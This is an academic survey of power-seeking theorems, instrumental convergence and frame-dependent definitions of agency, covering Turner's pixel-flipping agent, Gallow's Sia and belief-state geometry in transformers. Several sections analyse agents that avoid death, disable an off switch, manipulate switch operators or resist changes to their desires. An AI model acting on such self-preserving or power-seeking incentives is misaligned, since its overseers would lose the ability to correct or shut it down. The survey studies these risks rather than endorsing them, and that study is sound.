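Turner's pixel-flipping agent tends strongly to survive if its goal assigns values to whole sequences of images, tends weakly to survive if its goal assigns values to final images, and has no such tendency if its goal assigns values to images together with its own actions. The encoding view gives no way to choose between these results, because the camera and the buttons are the same in each case. On another view, nothing needs repair, because listing the outcomes makes a substantive assumption about which differences an agent may care about, and different assumptions about goals should lead to different predictions. When splitting a state changes a claim about most goals, we learn which assumption the claim depended on.

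### Films, final images and button presses

Turner's full example uses an image of 100 by 100 pixels and lasts 50 steps. If the agent flips pixel 1 first, it dies, and only one observation history (the whole sequence of images) is possible. If it flips pixel 2 first, it has 10,000 options at each of the 49 remaining steps, so 10^196 observation histories are possible.

If a goal favours dying, swapping the values of the death film and any surviving film makes it favour surviving. There are 10^196 such swaps, so for every utility function, at least 10^196 out of every 10^196 + 1 rearrangements favour pixel 2 or are indifferent. By Turner's comparison, two atoms picked at random from the universe are about 10^117 times more likely to be the same atom than a random goal is to favour dying.

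This works even if the agent survives. If one first move left it able to flip only two of the pixels, it would still have 2^49 films available, but the odds against that move would be roughly 10^181 to 1.

To compare kinds of goal, Turner shrinks the image to four pixels and keeps the 50 steps:

| What the goal assigns values to | Options after dying | Options after starting with pixel 2 | Share of rearranged goals that favour surviving |
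|---|---|---|---|
| Whole films | 1 | about 3 × 10^29 | all but about 1 in 3 × 10^29 |
| States, with the agent maximising average reward | 1 | 16 | 16/17 |
| Films and actions together | about 3 × 10^29 | about 3 × 10^29 | 1/2 |

The 16 in the middle row should be 8, because the agent can reach only half the images at the last step. The share is then 8/9, which is still far weaker than the tendency for films and far stronger than an even split.

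The middle row is weaker because a reward function must compute a film's value from the values of its images. If an agent maximises average reward and stays in its last image forever, only that image counts, so two films that end in the same image have the same value even if their earlier images differ. Turner infers that a random utility function over films might be far more dangerous in AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, than a random reward function in an optimal reinforcement learner.

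### Why counting actions removes the tendency

The bottom row splits evenly because each history that starts with pixel 1 can be paired with the history that starts with pixel 2 and continues with the same button presses. This world is deterministic, so the presses determine everything else, and the pairing covers every history on both sides.

Suppose a goal gives a value of 9 to the best history after pixel 1 and 7 to the best history after pixel 2. If matched histories exchange values, the 9 is now on the pixel 2 side, so the new goal favours surviving. Exchanging the values again restores the original goal. Goals that favour dying therefore pair off one to one with goals that favour surviving, and neither group can be larger. The same is true of any two first moves, so Turner expects optimal behaviour for a typical goal of this kind to look like random twitching. (Shah's utility function,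 which gives a point for each step at which an agent follows its policy, is one of these goals.)

The swap fails for goals over films. Such a goal gives all the histories of a dead agent the same value, because they look the same on camera. After the swap, those histories would have different values depending on button presses that did nothing, while many different films in which the agent survives would share one value. No goal over films assigns values this way. The pairing works only if we admit goals that depend on idle presses, and the tendency to survive returns when we exclude those goals.

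Excluding them is an assumption about the agent, and it is reasonable for most purposes. But admitting them doesn't make any particular agent safer. For example, an agent that wants to see as many paperclips as possible still avoids dying.

Goals over films and actions include some that a designer might want. For example, a utility function could give 0 to any history in which the agent disables its off switch, and otherwise a positive value that depends on the final state. If the agent can reach the same final state with or without disabling the switch, no utility function over final states can express this goal. Turner considers the goal a hack, because it rules out one bad action directly, and an agent with this goal might still manipulate the people at the switch.

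Chess programs provide a test of random goals over a fixed list. A program normally searches some number of moves ahead and scores the positions it finds. Programmers replaced the scores with random numbers and let versions with different search depths play each other. The versions that searched deeper kept winning. The best of many random numbers is usually higher than the best of a few, so they chose moves that left them more moves later, which is useful in chess.

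In the experiment, the list of positions came from the rules of chess. If someone had added a hundred pointless variants of castling, each leading to positions with their own random scores, a program would probably have castled at the first opportunity. So the experiment supports the counting argument for positions as chess players distinguish them, but it also shows how much the result depends on distinguishing them that way.

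### Rewards that depend on features

One way to restrict the admissible goals is to let a reward depend only on features that designers can observe and would plausibly reward. Turner gives an example with a triangle on the left and a circle and a star on the right. If every shape has some positive value, two thirds of such goals favour the right.

Splitting a place by a detail that isn't a feature doesn't change this share. If the triangle's square becomes a million states, one for each arrangement of dust, they all still count as "triangle", and the right is still best for two thirds of goals. But suppose the feature "triangle" is split into red, green and blue triangles, each with its own weight in the reward, and the agent can choose among them. The left then has three valued features and the right has two, so the share of goals favouring the right falls to two fifths. A modeller therefore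 needs a reason for the list of features. For a reward function, this is easy to find, because engineers have to write the features into the code.

Once the features are fixed, it may be possible to predict behaviour without counting. Turner imagines training a system on StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end:

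- If all the weights are zero, every game earns the same reward, so training has nothing to reinforce and the system loses quickly.
- If all the weights are negative, the system learns to get rid of its resources, after which it doesn't matter whether it loses.
- If any weight is positive, the system learns to gather that resource, and it has to stay in the game to do so.

A commenter objected to the prediction for negative weights, arguing that a player with a huge starting stock might build factories to spend it faster and might attack its opponent to prevent interference. Turner replied that he had assumed an opponent with fixed behaviour, and that in the standard game a player can spend the starting resources on a unit or two. He agreed that other games could create other incentives. So a list of features narrows down what the agent may care about, but a forecaster still has to work out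 what those goals require in a particular game.

### Do simple goals restore the tendency?

Another restriction is to weight goals by simplicity, as ofer proposed in the dispute about logs. Under a simplicity prior, a goal has a probability of roughly 2^(−K), where K is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it. Arbitrary assignments of value to films can only be computed by extremely long programs, so they get almost no weight.

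Turner and Shah hoped to show that power-seeking would stay likely under such a prior. If a goal that favours dying has probability p, a short program could search for a suitable swap and apply it, turning the goal into one that favours surviving. If the search program takes c bits, the new goal has a probability of at least about p × 2^(−c). Shah suggested that N suitable swaps would give N such goals, making surviving much more likely than dying.

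ofer pointed out that the program also has to specify which of the N swaps to use, which takes about log₂ N bits. Each new goal is then guaranteed only p × 2^(−c) / N, and all of them together p × 2^(−c). The N cancels, so this argument gets nothing from the 10^196 films.

The constant c is also large, because the program needs a model of the environment to find a swap. ofer estimated that even a very simple model would take far more than 100 bits. Even at 100 bits, the argument guarantees only that surviving is at least 10^(−30) times as likely as dying. Shah withdrew the claim, and Turner corrected the post in which he had treated c as independent of the environment.

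Simple goals may still have the tendency even though this proof fails. The new goals might have much shorter programs than the ones the proof constructs, and many simple goals, such as having as many paperclips as possible, plainly favour survival. But for goals over films and actions, Turner expects a simplicity prior to change the numbers without producing much of a tendency, because "One point for pressing this button at step 7" is about equally short for every button.

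It also matters whether a prior favours simple agents or simple goals, and training might select for either. An agent that presses buttons at random can be a very short program, but a utility function that fits its behaviour gets longer with every press.

### Small worlds and grand worlds

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), asks what a superintelligent agent called Sia would choose if we knew nothing about its desires. A desire function assigns a number to each world, meaning a way everything could turn out for all Sia knows. Gallow adapts two terms from the statistician Leonard Savage. A decision is small-world if some world could result from more than one available act, and grand-world if each world includes enough detail to show which act led to it.

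Suppose Sia can choose any of several prizes for certain, or take a gamble that leaves the prize to chance. If a world specifies only which prize Sia gets, no desires make the gamble better than every certain act, since Sia could take its favourite prize. If a world also specifies how Sia got the prize, a liking for surprises could lead Sia to prefer the gamble. Gallow proves that in any grand-world decision, each act is the single best one for infinitely many desire functions.

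Gallow holds that real decisions are grand-world because the real world contains these details. Suppose Sia most wants to calculate digits of π, and it could take a break to turn humanity's atoms into something more useful. A forecaster who describes outcomes only by the number of digits calculated assumes that Sia doesn't mind the break itself. Similarly, if "rich" is one outcome however Thorstad got the money, the description leaves out his reason for not robbing the bank.

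Adding such details tends to weaken convergence, as it did for the pixel-flipping agent. Suppose Sia can either keep its present desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or change its desires, after which it will choose a. If only the prizes matter, changing is never better, and keeping is strictly better for half of all desires. In a grand-world version, "a after changing", "a after keeping" and "b after keeping" are three different worlds. If their values are drawn independently from the same distribution, changing is best a third of the time. Sia is still more likely to keep its desires than to change them, and keeping one's desires is the only item on Bostrom's list of common means that Gallow's analysis supports.

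### Two acts are even, but three may not be

Gallow represents ignorance about Sia by drawing the value of each world at random. The values all have the same mean, and each is as likely to be a given amount above the mean as below it. They are also independent, so learning one doesn't help predict the others.

According to Gallow's Proposition 3, Sia is then as likely to prefer act A to act B as B to A, for any two acts with different expected consequences. This is because reflecting every world's value about the mean, so that 3 above becomes 3 below, reverses Sia's preference between A and B, and the reflected desires are exactly as likely as the originals. The argument doesn't depend on the number of worlds, so the proposition stays true when we split a world and draw the values afresh.

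This is consistent with the result that going right is optimal for three quarters of goals in the seven-state example, because Proposition 3 compares complete plans. "Go right, then to state 4" is as likely to beat "go down" as to lose to it, but three of the four plans that end in an absorbing state begin by going right. A commenter on a draft of Gallow's paper objected to using Proposition 3 against instrumental convergence for this reason, arguing that what matters is how many of the best plans begin with, say, acquiring technology, not how two particular plans compare.

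Gallow's treatment of sequences allows for this. If Sia can take a prize today or wait for another tomorrow, and the choice repeats each day, most plans begin with waiting, so Sia will probably wait. But a bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards staying alive. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can either take a safe exit or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again after each round it survives. With up to ten rounds, one plan exits at once and ten start with the gun. If every plan is equally likely, the probability that Sia plays is 10/11.

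### Splitting a certain outcome by a coin toss

Proposition 4 concerns decisions in which more than two acts compete, and it is more sensitive to description. Let P_A(W) be the probability that Sia gives to world W on the supposition that it chooses act A. Gallow measures how concentrated these probabilities are by

$$\lVert P_A\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

An act with one certain result scores 1, and an act that spreads its probability over more worlds scores lower. An act's expected utility is an average over its worlds, and averages of independent values vary less than single values. If the values have a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the standard deviation of the act's expected utility is proportional to this score. An act with a high score is therefore more often the best, and also more often the worst. Gallow concludes that in grand-world decisions, Sia is biased towards acts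 that leave less to chance. In an example with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

Suppose Sia has three acts, each with one certain result. Each act scores 1 and is best a third of the time. Now split the result of act A by whether a coin that A sets spinning lands heads or tails, and draw a separate value for each half. The score of A becomes

$$\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}\approx 0.71$$

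The probability that Sia chooses A falls from 33.3 to 30.4 per cent. With ten tosses and separate values for all 1,024 sequences, it falls to just over 25 per cent. It can't fall below 25 per cent, because Gallow's Proposition 5 guarantees each of n acts a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1) in a grand-world decision.

If the halves keep the value of the whole, A's expected utility and the probability of choosing A don't change. The probability also stays the same if someone tosses the coin whatever Sia does and we split the results of all three acts, because the scores all drop to 0.71 and only their ratios matter. So the bias in Proposition 4 depends on dividing the results of some acts more finely than those of others.

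On the view that outcomes specify what an agent may care about, this is correct. Giving heads and tails separate values describes an agent that might love one and hate the other, and for that agent act A is a gamble.

Gallow doubts that the bias supports predictions of catastrophe. Sia may leave more to chance by improving its own intelligence, since it can't foresee what it would then choose. A future without humans might be more predictable, but a plan to eliminate them would depend on how they responded. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or cognitive enhancement, both of which Tarsney counts as ways of gaining power.

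### Moving the arbitrary choice into the goals

Critics can reply that this view only moves the problem, because the modeller must now justify a list of admissible goals instead of a list of states. The modeller can make survival almost certain by choosing goals over films, likely by choosing rewards on states, or no better than even by choosing goals over films and actions. Calling the choice "substantive" doesn't give the modeller a way to choose among these.

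The best reply is that evidence can support or undermine a claim about goals, but not a mere choice of notation. For example, we can ask whether a system that values the heads version of an outcome will also value the tails version. Several commenters on Gallow's draft rejected the independence assumption because an agent should usually value similar worlds similarly.

Let r be the correlation between the values of the two halves, so that r = 0 means separate draws and r = 1 means that both halves always have the same value. Act A's score of 0.71 is then replaced by

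$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

At r = 0.9 this is 0.97, and Sia chooses A 33.1 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as before the split. Carrying a goal over and recounting goals are therefore two ends of a scale, and a system's position on it depends on how training shaped its values.

High correlation helps less when an agent can choose among the parts. In the seven-state example, suppose values are normally distributed and state 3 is split into a million states, with a correlation of 0.99 between any two. Going right is then best about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent before the split and three in a million if the values are independent. The figure is still below 75 per cent because a million slightly different options include some unusually good ones.

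Under this reply, a forecaster must say something about real systems. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects a catastrophe must expect agents that give far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, or that value something else enough to outweigh it. He thinks current training makes such extreme goals less likely than older examples suggest. When he told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it still refused to give everyone tumours for research. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do when acting on its own, but it is relevant to which goals a forecaster should allow for.

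Turner now thinks, similarly, that his theorems are interesting as results about a utility function inside an agent, defined over the concepts it uses to plan, and not as results about optimal policies for a reward function. On this view, two situations should be separate outcomes if the agent treats them as different when it plans. The modeller would then have to discover the list of outcomes, and a system that doesn't plan in this way might not have one.

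## The view that agency exists only relative to a frame

If a system might have no list of outcomes of its own, it is unclear whether it is an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this question has no answer until someone has made a set of commitments, called a reference frame. A frame specifies a list of states, where the agent ends, what counts as its goal and what counts as adapting.

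### Four commitments

Abel and colleagues start from a definition that Barandiaran and others proposed in 2009. A system has agency if it meets four conditions, and each requires a prior choice:

- Boundary: the system is distinct from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can be part of the person or part of the world, depending on the activity.
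- Source of action: the system moves itself, as a bird does when it flaps its wings and a wall does not when a wrecking ball knocks it over. To apply this test, an observer has to choose which causes to consider.
- Goal: the system aims at something. But a broken thermostat that is stuck at 20 degrees fits the goal of 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The observer needs a principle for ruling out such goals.
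- Adaptation: the system changes its behaviour in response to its inputs, and the observer has to decide which changes count.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heater on below that temperature and off above it. Two frames can both draw the boundary around the device, treat the switching as its own action and count "keep the room at 20 degrees" as a goal, but define adaptation differently. In the first, any change of output in response to an input is adaptation. The thermostat heats at 18 degrees and stops at 22, so it adapts and meets all four conditions. In the second, a system adapts only if its response to the same input changes over time. The thermostat fails this condition because it always heats at 18 degrees. It is therefore an agent in the first frame but not in the second, although its behaviour is the same in both.

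Whether people pass the stricter test depends on what counts as an "input". A child who burns a hand on a stove treats the next stove differently, so the child seems to pass if both stoves count as the same input. If the input is everything that has happened to the child so far, the child never gets the same input twice, and we can describe the child's behaviour as a fixed function of that history. Abel and colleagues cite a theorem that any policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes of behaviour an observer considers meaningful.

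The four parts of the argument are not equally convincing. Moving the boundary changes which system we are asking about, so it is no surprise that the answer can change too. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this and rest their case on all four conditions. They also call the choices arbitrary, but that doesn't follow from the fact that someone has to make them. We have reason to reject a rule that lets a rock have the goal of seeming like a rock, because such a rule predicts nothing. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we might select frames by their predictive power. Their argument is purely philosophical, so we should also check whether mathematical definitions of intelligence and agency have the same problem.

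### Intelligence in another programming language

AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings. It considers every environment that a program could simulate and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Its simplicity prior gives each environment a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. K depends on the programming language, which is set by the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

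In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used such weights to define the intelligence of any policy π:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi}$$

Here w_ν is the weight of environment ν, and V is π's expected discounted reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same language as the measure.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of language for describing environments can make all policies, including AIXI's, equally intelligent. In their example, an agent presses one of two buttons at each step for a fixed number of steps. In a specially designed language, every program begins with one extra bit for each step, and a 1 swaps the two buttons at that step. Every environment then appears equally often with the buttons either way round, so neither button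 is ever the better choice.

Other languages make AIXI follow any computable policy, such as doing nothing. These languages have a very short program for an environment that seems normal while the agent does nothing. Once the agent does anything else, the environment gives zero reward forever. Suppose AIXI gives this environment a weight of 99 per cent and its usual mixture of environments 1 per cent. If it expects a reward of 0.3 from doing nothing, it will do nothing, because any other action has an expected reward of at most 0.01. It also never finds out that acting would not end its rewards, since an agent that does nothing would observe the same things under both hypotheses.

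Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI with one language can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses another language. Any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the measure uses a suitable language. The choice of language doesn't change a policy's reward in any environment, only the weight each environment gets. Claims about most goals also depend on weights, which change when a modeller splits a state.

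### Why the invariance theorem doesn't help

By a well-known theorem, the choice of language seems to matter little. Any universal machine can run a compiler for another machine's language, so if the compiler is c bits long, switching machines adds at most c bits to the length of the shortest program. This is usually good enough for prediction. Ray Solomonoff's method uses the same kind of weights, and when it predicts a computable sequence, a change of language adds only a limited number of errors, however long the sequence is.

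But c extra bits of program length can divide an environment's weight by 2^c. The theorem guarantees only that a policy with a score of 0.9 in one language scores at least 0.9/2^c in another. With a compiler of only 20 bits, this lower bound is about 0.0000009, so the theorem allows almost any score in the second language and does not rule out two policies swapping places in the ranking.

A bad initial bias is also easier to correct in prediction, because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so its bias can keep it from seeing the evidence that would correct that bias.

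We could allow only languages with short compilers to and from some ordinary language. But for a threat like the one above, with a threshold of 0.01, Leike and Hutter's bound on the compiler in one direction is only 7 bits. In the other direction, the compiler's length depends partly on the complexity of the enforced policy, and "do nothing" is simple. We would also have to choose the ordinary language. Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by weighting languages according to how easily they simulate one another, but the stable set of weights he sought doesn't exist.

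The result has limits. In a class of environments where an agent can always recover from its mistakes, a sufficiently far-sighted agent eventually does as well as possible despite its initial bias. Making AIXI explore more also helps in the long run, whichever language is used, but the agent then has to try actions it expects to be disastrous.

Leike and Hutter's results concern how intelligent a policy is, and a policy with a low score might still belong to an agent. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) addresses agency directly. It starts with even odds that a system is an agent, described by its goal, or a device, described by a rule from inputs to outputs, and then updates those odds based on what the system does. A thermostat is a borderline case because "keep the temperature near the setting" and "heat when it's cold" are about equally simple. For a neural network that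 plays Go, "it wants to win" is much simpler than a list of the network's weights.

If only the length of a description matters, not its computing time, a fixed interpreter can turn any description of an agent into a description of a device. With an interpreter of c bits, the odds that a system is an agent cannot exceed about 2^c to 1, however long we watch it. In a language where the interpreter takes one bit, the probability stays below about two thirds. Orseau and colleagues note that accounting for computing time greatly weakens this effect.

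### Agents in a causal model

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their test uses experiments. A mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares and can go left or right, but it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it 70 per cent of the time by going right and 30 per cent by going left. If the experimenters lower that probability to 0.1 and the mouse, once it has learned this, goes left instead, its direction is a decision. To check whether the mouse cares about position for its own sake, they make its chance of getting the cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the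 ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

The result depends on which variables the model includes, as Kenton and colleagues point out. They give the example of a designer's blueprint, the thermometer that a factory builds from it, and whether the thermometer gives correct readings:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
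| Thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

The thermometer is neither a decision nor a goal in the first model, but it is a decision in the second and a goal in the third. Whether a thermostat counts as an agent also depends on the frame. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would keep switching as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, which are frozen after training.

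The number of agents can also change with the description. In an actor-critic system, one component chooses actions according to ratings from another, which tries to predict rewards accurately. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in a detailed model of the system and one in a coarser model. Both models are accurate, but a third, which treats only the critic as an agent, wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence its environment.

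### Two buttons that do the same thing

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the causal test also depends on labels. Kenton and colleagues treat some variables as "mechanisms", which determine how other variables behave. Removing these labels from a model of a mouse leaves essentially the same model, but it no longer contains an agent.

Their alternative, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, measures how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For one choice among n actions, the score is

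$$\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_\beta(D)\right]-\log\frac{1}{n},\qquad \pi_\beta(d)\propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d]}$$

D is the action taken, π is the system's actual policy, and π_β is the most random policy that achieves a given level of success at the goal U. Raising β from zero makes π_β more successful, and a negative β makes it worse than random.

Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time and away from it 20 per cent. The best prediction assigns the same probabilities, and its average log-probability is −0.50. A random guess has −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. Multiplying all utilities by the same number or renaming the actions doesn't change the score.

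Duplicating an action changes the score. If the mouse has two buttons that both take it towards the cheese, the best prediction gives each of them 40 per cent, and the score is 0.8 log 0.4 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log ⅓, or 0.04. The score is the same whichever of the two buttons the mouse prefers.

| Buttons towards the cheese | Buttons away from it | Success of random pressing | Score of the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
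| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 1 | 4/5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.03 |

The mouse gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time in every row. The score measures how far this is from the success rate of pressing buttons at random, which depends on the number of buttons. With four buttons towards the cheese, the mouse does exactly as well as chance. With eight, it does worse than chance, and the goal-based prediction that best fits its behaviour is that it slightly avoids cheese.

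The lower score is reasonable if the buttons are real, since success is weaker evidence of a goal when most buttons lead to it. On Turner's encoding view, the mouse's design would determine the number of buttons. But if a modeller has only split the action "towards" according to which paw moves first, we learn nothing new about the mouse from the lower score. A modeller could merge actions with the same effects before computing the score, but would then have to decide which effects matter.

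MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on which variables are chosen and how finely they are divided. They interpret it as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal. The score also depends on the choice of goal. In one experiment, an agent in a grid received a reward for reaching any of four squares. Its optimal policy scored 18.9 for that goal and about 35 when an algorithm could search for the best-fitting goal, because the policy always headed for the nearest of the four squares. If goals can be about the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, and so would Shah's robot at the wall.

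### Is agency like velocity?

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. They propose that an agent must at least be able to change the rule by which it processes inputs, as a result of its own earlier activity. A system with memory but a fixed rule doesn't qualify.

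Kagan and colleagues illustrate this with memristors, electrical components whose resistance depends on their past inputs. As they gradually raised the input frequency in a simulation, an ordinary memristor's sensitivity settled at a constant level, while sensitivity rose in a modified memristor that adjusts its own amplitude and bias. The two devices do behave differently, but the modified one adjusts itself according to fixed equations, so we could also count its amplitude and bias as part of its memory and say that its rule never changes. Kagan and colleagues use the same reasoning to classify the ordinary memristor as a device with a fixed rule. Their condition therefore also requires a prior decision about what counts as adaptation.

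Another problem with the objection is that a property can be relative to a frame and still be objective. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres per hour on a train travelling at 100 moves at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the platform. Physics has no absolute motion that would make one of these speeds the correct one, as Perry argues in the case of special relativity in *No Speed of Light*. But the passenger's speed relative to each frame isn't a matter of opinion. The sentence "The passenger is moving at 5 kilometres per hour" is incomplete, and the context supplies the missing frame.

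*How Do Causes Depend on Us* distinguishes relativity to a frame from a case where a quantity is defined without reference to people, but only facts about us explain why we single it out. Agency might depend on us in both ways. Once someone specifies a boundary, a set of causes, and standards for goals and adaptation, whether a thermostat meets those standards doesn't depend on who is asking. Our interests may still explain why we chose them.

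Velocity has the further advantage of a rule for converting between frames. Given the train's speed and the passenger's speed relative to the train, we can work out the passenger's speed relative to the platform, or work backwards. At very high speeds, a different formula applies.

For some changes of frame, goal-directedness has a similar rule if we use a variant of the score, mentioned by MacDermott and colleagues, that is negative for systems that do worse than chance. We can then work out from the old score how often the mouse gets the cheese, and from that the new score. The score as defined above doesn't allow this, because a mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19. When we add a second button towards the cheese, the first mouse's score falls to 0.04 and the second's rises to 0.46.

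For a change of goal, they prove only an inequality. If a system's decisions affect next week's result only through tomorrow's situation, its score for tomorrow's situation is at least as high as its score for next week's result. We can't work out the size of the difference from this inequality.

In causal models, the conversion works only from a larger model to a smaller one. Someone with the three-variable model of the thermometer can leave out the blueprint and work out what the smaller model will imply, but nobody can recover the blueprint from the smaller model alone. Kenton and colleagues work through one example of leaving out variables and hope to study the question more generally.

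Cartesian frames provide mathematical maps between different ways of dividing a world into agent and environment. But Abel and colleagues give no rule for converting between standards of adaptation, such as from "any change of output counts as adaptation" to "only a new response to the same input counts". They haven't yet defined frames mathematically, though they expect that someone can. For now, two people who use different standards can't convert one verdict on a thermostat into the other. They have to apply each standard separately to what the thermostat does.

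## Whether trained systems supply their own division of states

Observers who disagree about a thermostat each judge it by their own standard. But if a trained system itself treats certain situations as the same, a forecaster may be able to use the system's division of states instead of choosing one.

### Inputs, representations and choices

Suppose the cleaning robot has a camera, and a neural network turns each image into an action. In the dock, the camera can register three lamp settings and a thousand arrangements of dust, so it can produce 3,000 different images. Inside the network, each image becomes a list of numbers called activations. In a late layer, the activations might vary with the lamp but not with the dust, so there would be only three different lists. The robot might then take the same action for all three, so grouping the images by action would leave one group.

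The number of dock states is therefore 3,000 if we go by what the inputs distinguish, three by the internal representation, and one by the robot's choices. Each division merges states from the one before, because images with the same activations in that layer must lead to the same action probabilities. Turner's encoding defence uses the division by inputs, while most experiments have studied the division by internal representation.

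### Histories with the same future

A system that predicts a sequence can treat two histories alike if they make no difference to what comes next. Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, makes this precise. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if

$$P(\text{future}\mid h)=P(\text{future}\mid h')\quad\text{for every possible future sequence.}$$

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. An observer starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle. If the first two digits are "01", the random digit must come next. If they are "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Either way, the next digit is as likely to be 0 as 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 if the observer first saw "01",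 and is 1 with probability 3/4 if the observer first saw "10". The two histories therefore belong to different causal states.

This definition removes the arbitrary choice between hidden mechanisms that generate the same sequences. Causal states depend only on the observed symbols, so they stay the same even if a modeller splits a mechanism's hidden states into duplicates. They can change if the symbols do. For example, there are more causal states if each digit also has a colour that helps to predict later colours.

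Shai and colleagues looked for these divisions in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They used belief states, which are the probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to the source's hidden states after seeing a history. If the source has no redundant hidden states, different belief states lead to different predictions about future outputs.

Their first source had three hidden states and emitted three symbols, and its belief states formed a fractal pattern inside a triangle. They trained a transformer to predict the next symbol, then fitted a linear map from its residual stream to the belief states. The residual stream is a set of 64 running totals that each layer reads and adds to. The map reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief state went with which history, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

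For that source, the probabilities of the next symbol already determine the belief state. A second source, which emitted two random bits followed by a third that was 1 only if the first two differed, has 36 belief states, many with the same next-bit probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. The match appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers. The transformer's representations distinguished histories that differ only in their later consequences, even though it was trained to predict one bit at a time.

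### Larger models and stricter controls

Those sources had at most five hidden states. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models not trained on such data. They prompted the models with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 sources, and linear maps recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When they replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief state with that of a different belief, the models' predictions shifted to match the new belief. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports that a model trained on text that looks natural had belief states over eight hidden states, though they were noisier than an ideal observer's.

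A linear map can also find structure that training did not create. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sources with four hidden states. When the symbols gave clear evidence of the hidden state, a linear map recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.925 and an average error of 0.029, compared with an error of 0.032 for an untrained transformer of the same design. With less clear symbols, the errors were 0.0246 for the trained transformer and 0.0247 for the untrained one. Even without training, the architecture passed on enough information about recent symbols for the map itself to compute the beliefs.

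X's swap test is more informative. It replaces the activations for one history with those for another and measures how much the output changes. If a network treats histories in the same state alike, a swap within a state should change the output less than a swap between states. The difference between the two effects was 0.227 when the symbols clearly indicated the hidden state, 0.072 when they indicated it less clearly, and only 0.002 when they carried little information about it.

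A network's division can also be coarser than the causal states. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into a single stream with 432 possible symbols. Tracking the processes jointly takes 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately takes 10. The trained transformer used about 11. The researchers then added noise that made beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so tracking them separately lost information. The networks still settled into about 10 dimensions early in training and expanded only later. Until then, they merged histories that an ideal predictor would keep apart, so analyzing the data alone would have given the wrong division for these networks.

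Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, found the same separate tracking for two processes that respond to each other, as interacting agents do. Linear maps recovered the beliefs about each process with an R² of at least 0.992. But merging the observed symbols can destroy the separation. They also prove that any pair of sequences could have come from two agents in a feedback loop, so finding two separate sets of beliefs inside a network doesn't show that the data came from two agents.

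### Routes to the same street corner

To supply a division of states, a system also has to merge histories that lead to the same state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for Manhattan taxi rides do this. Each state is an intersection paired with a destination. The researchers took two routes to the same state and checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after both.

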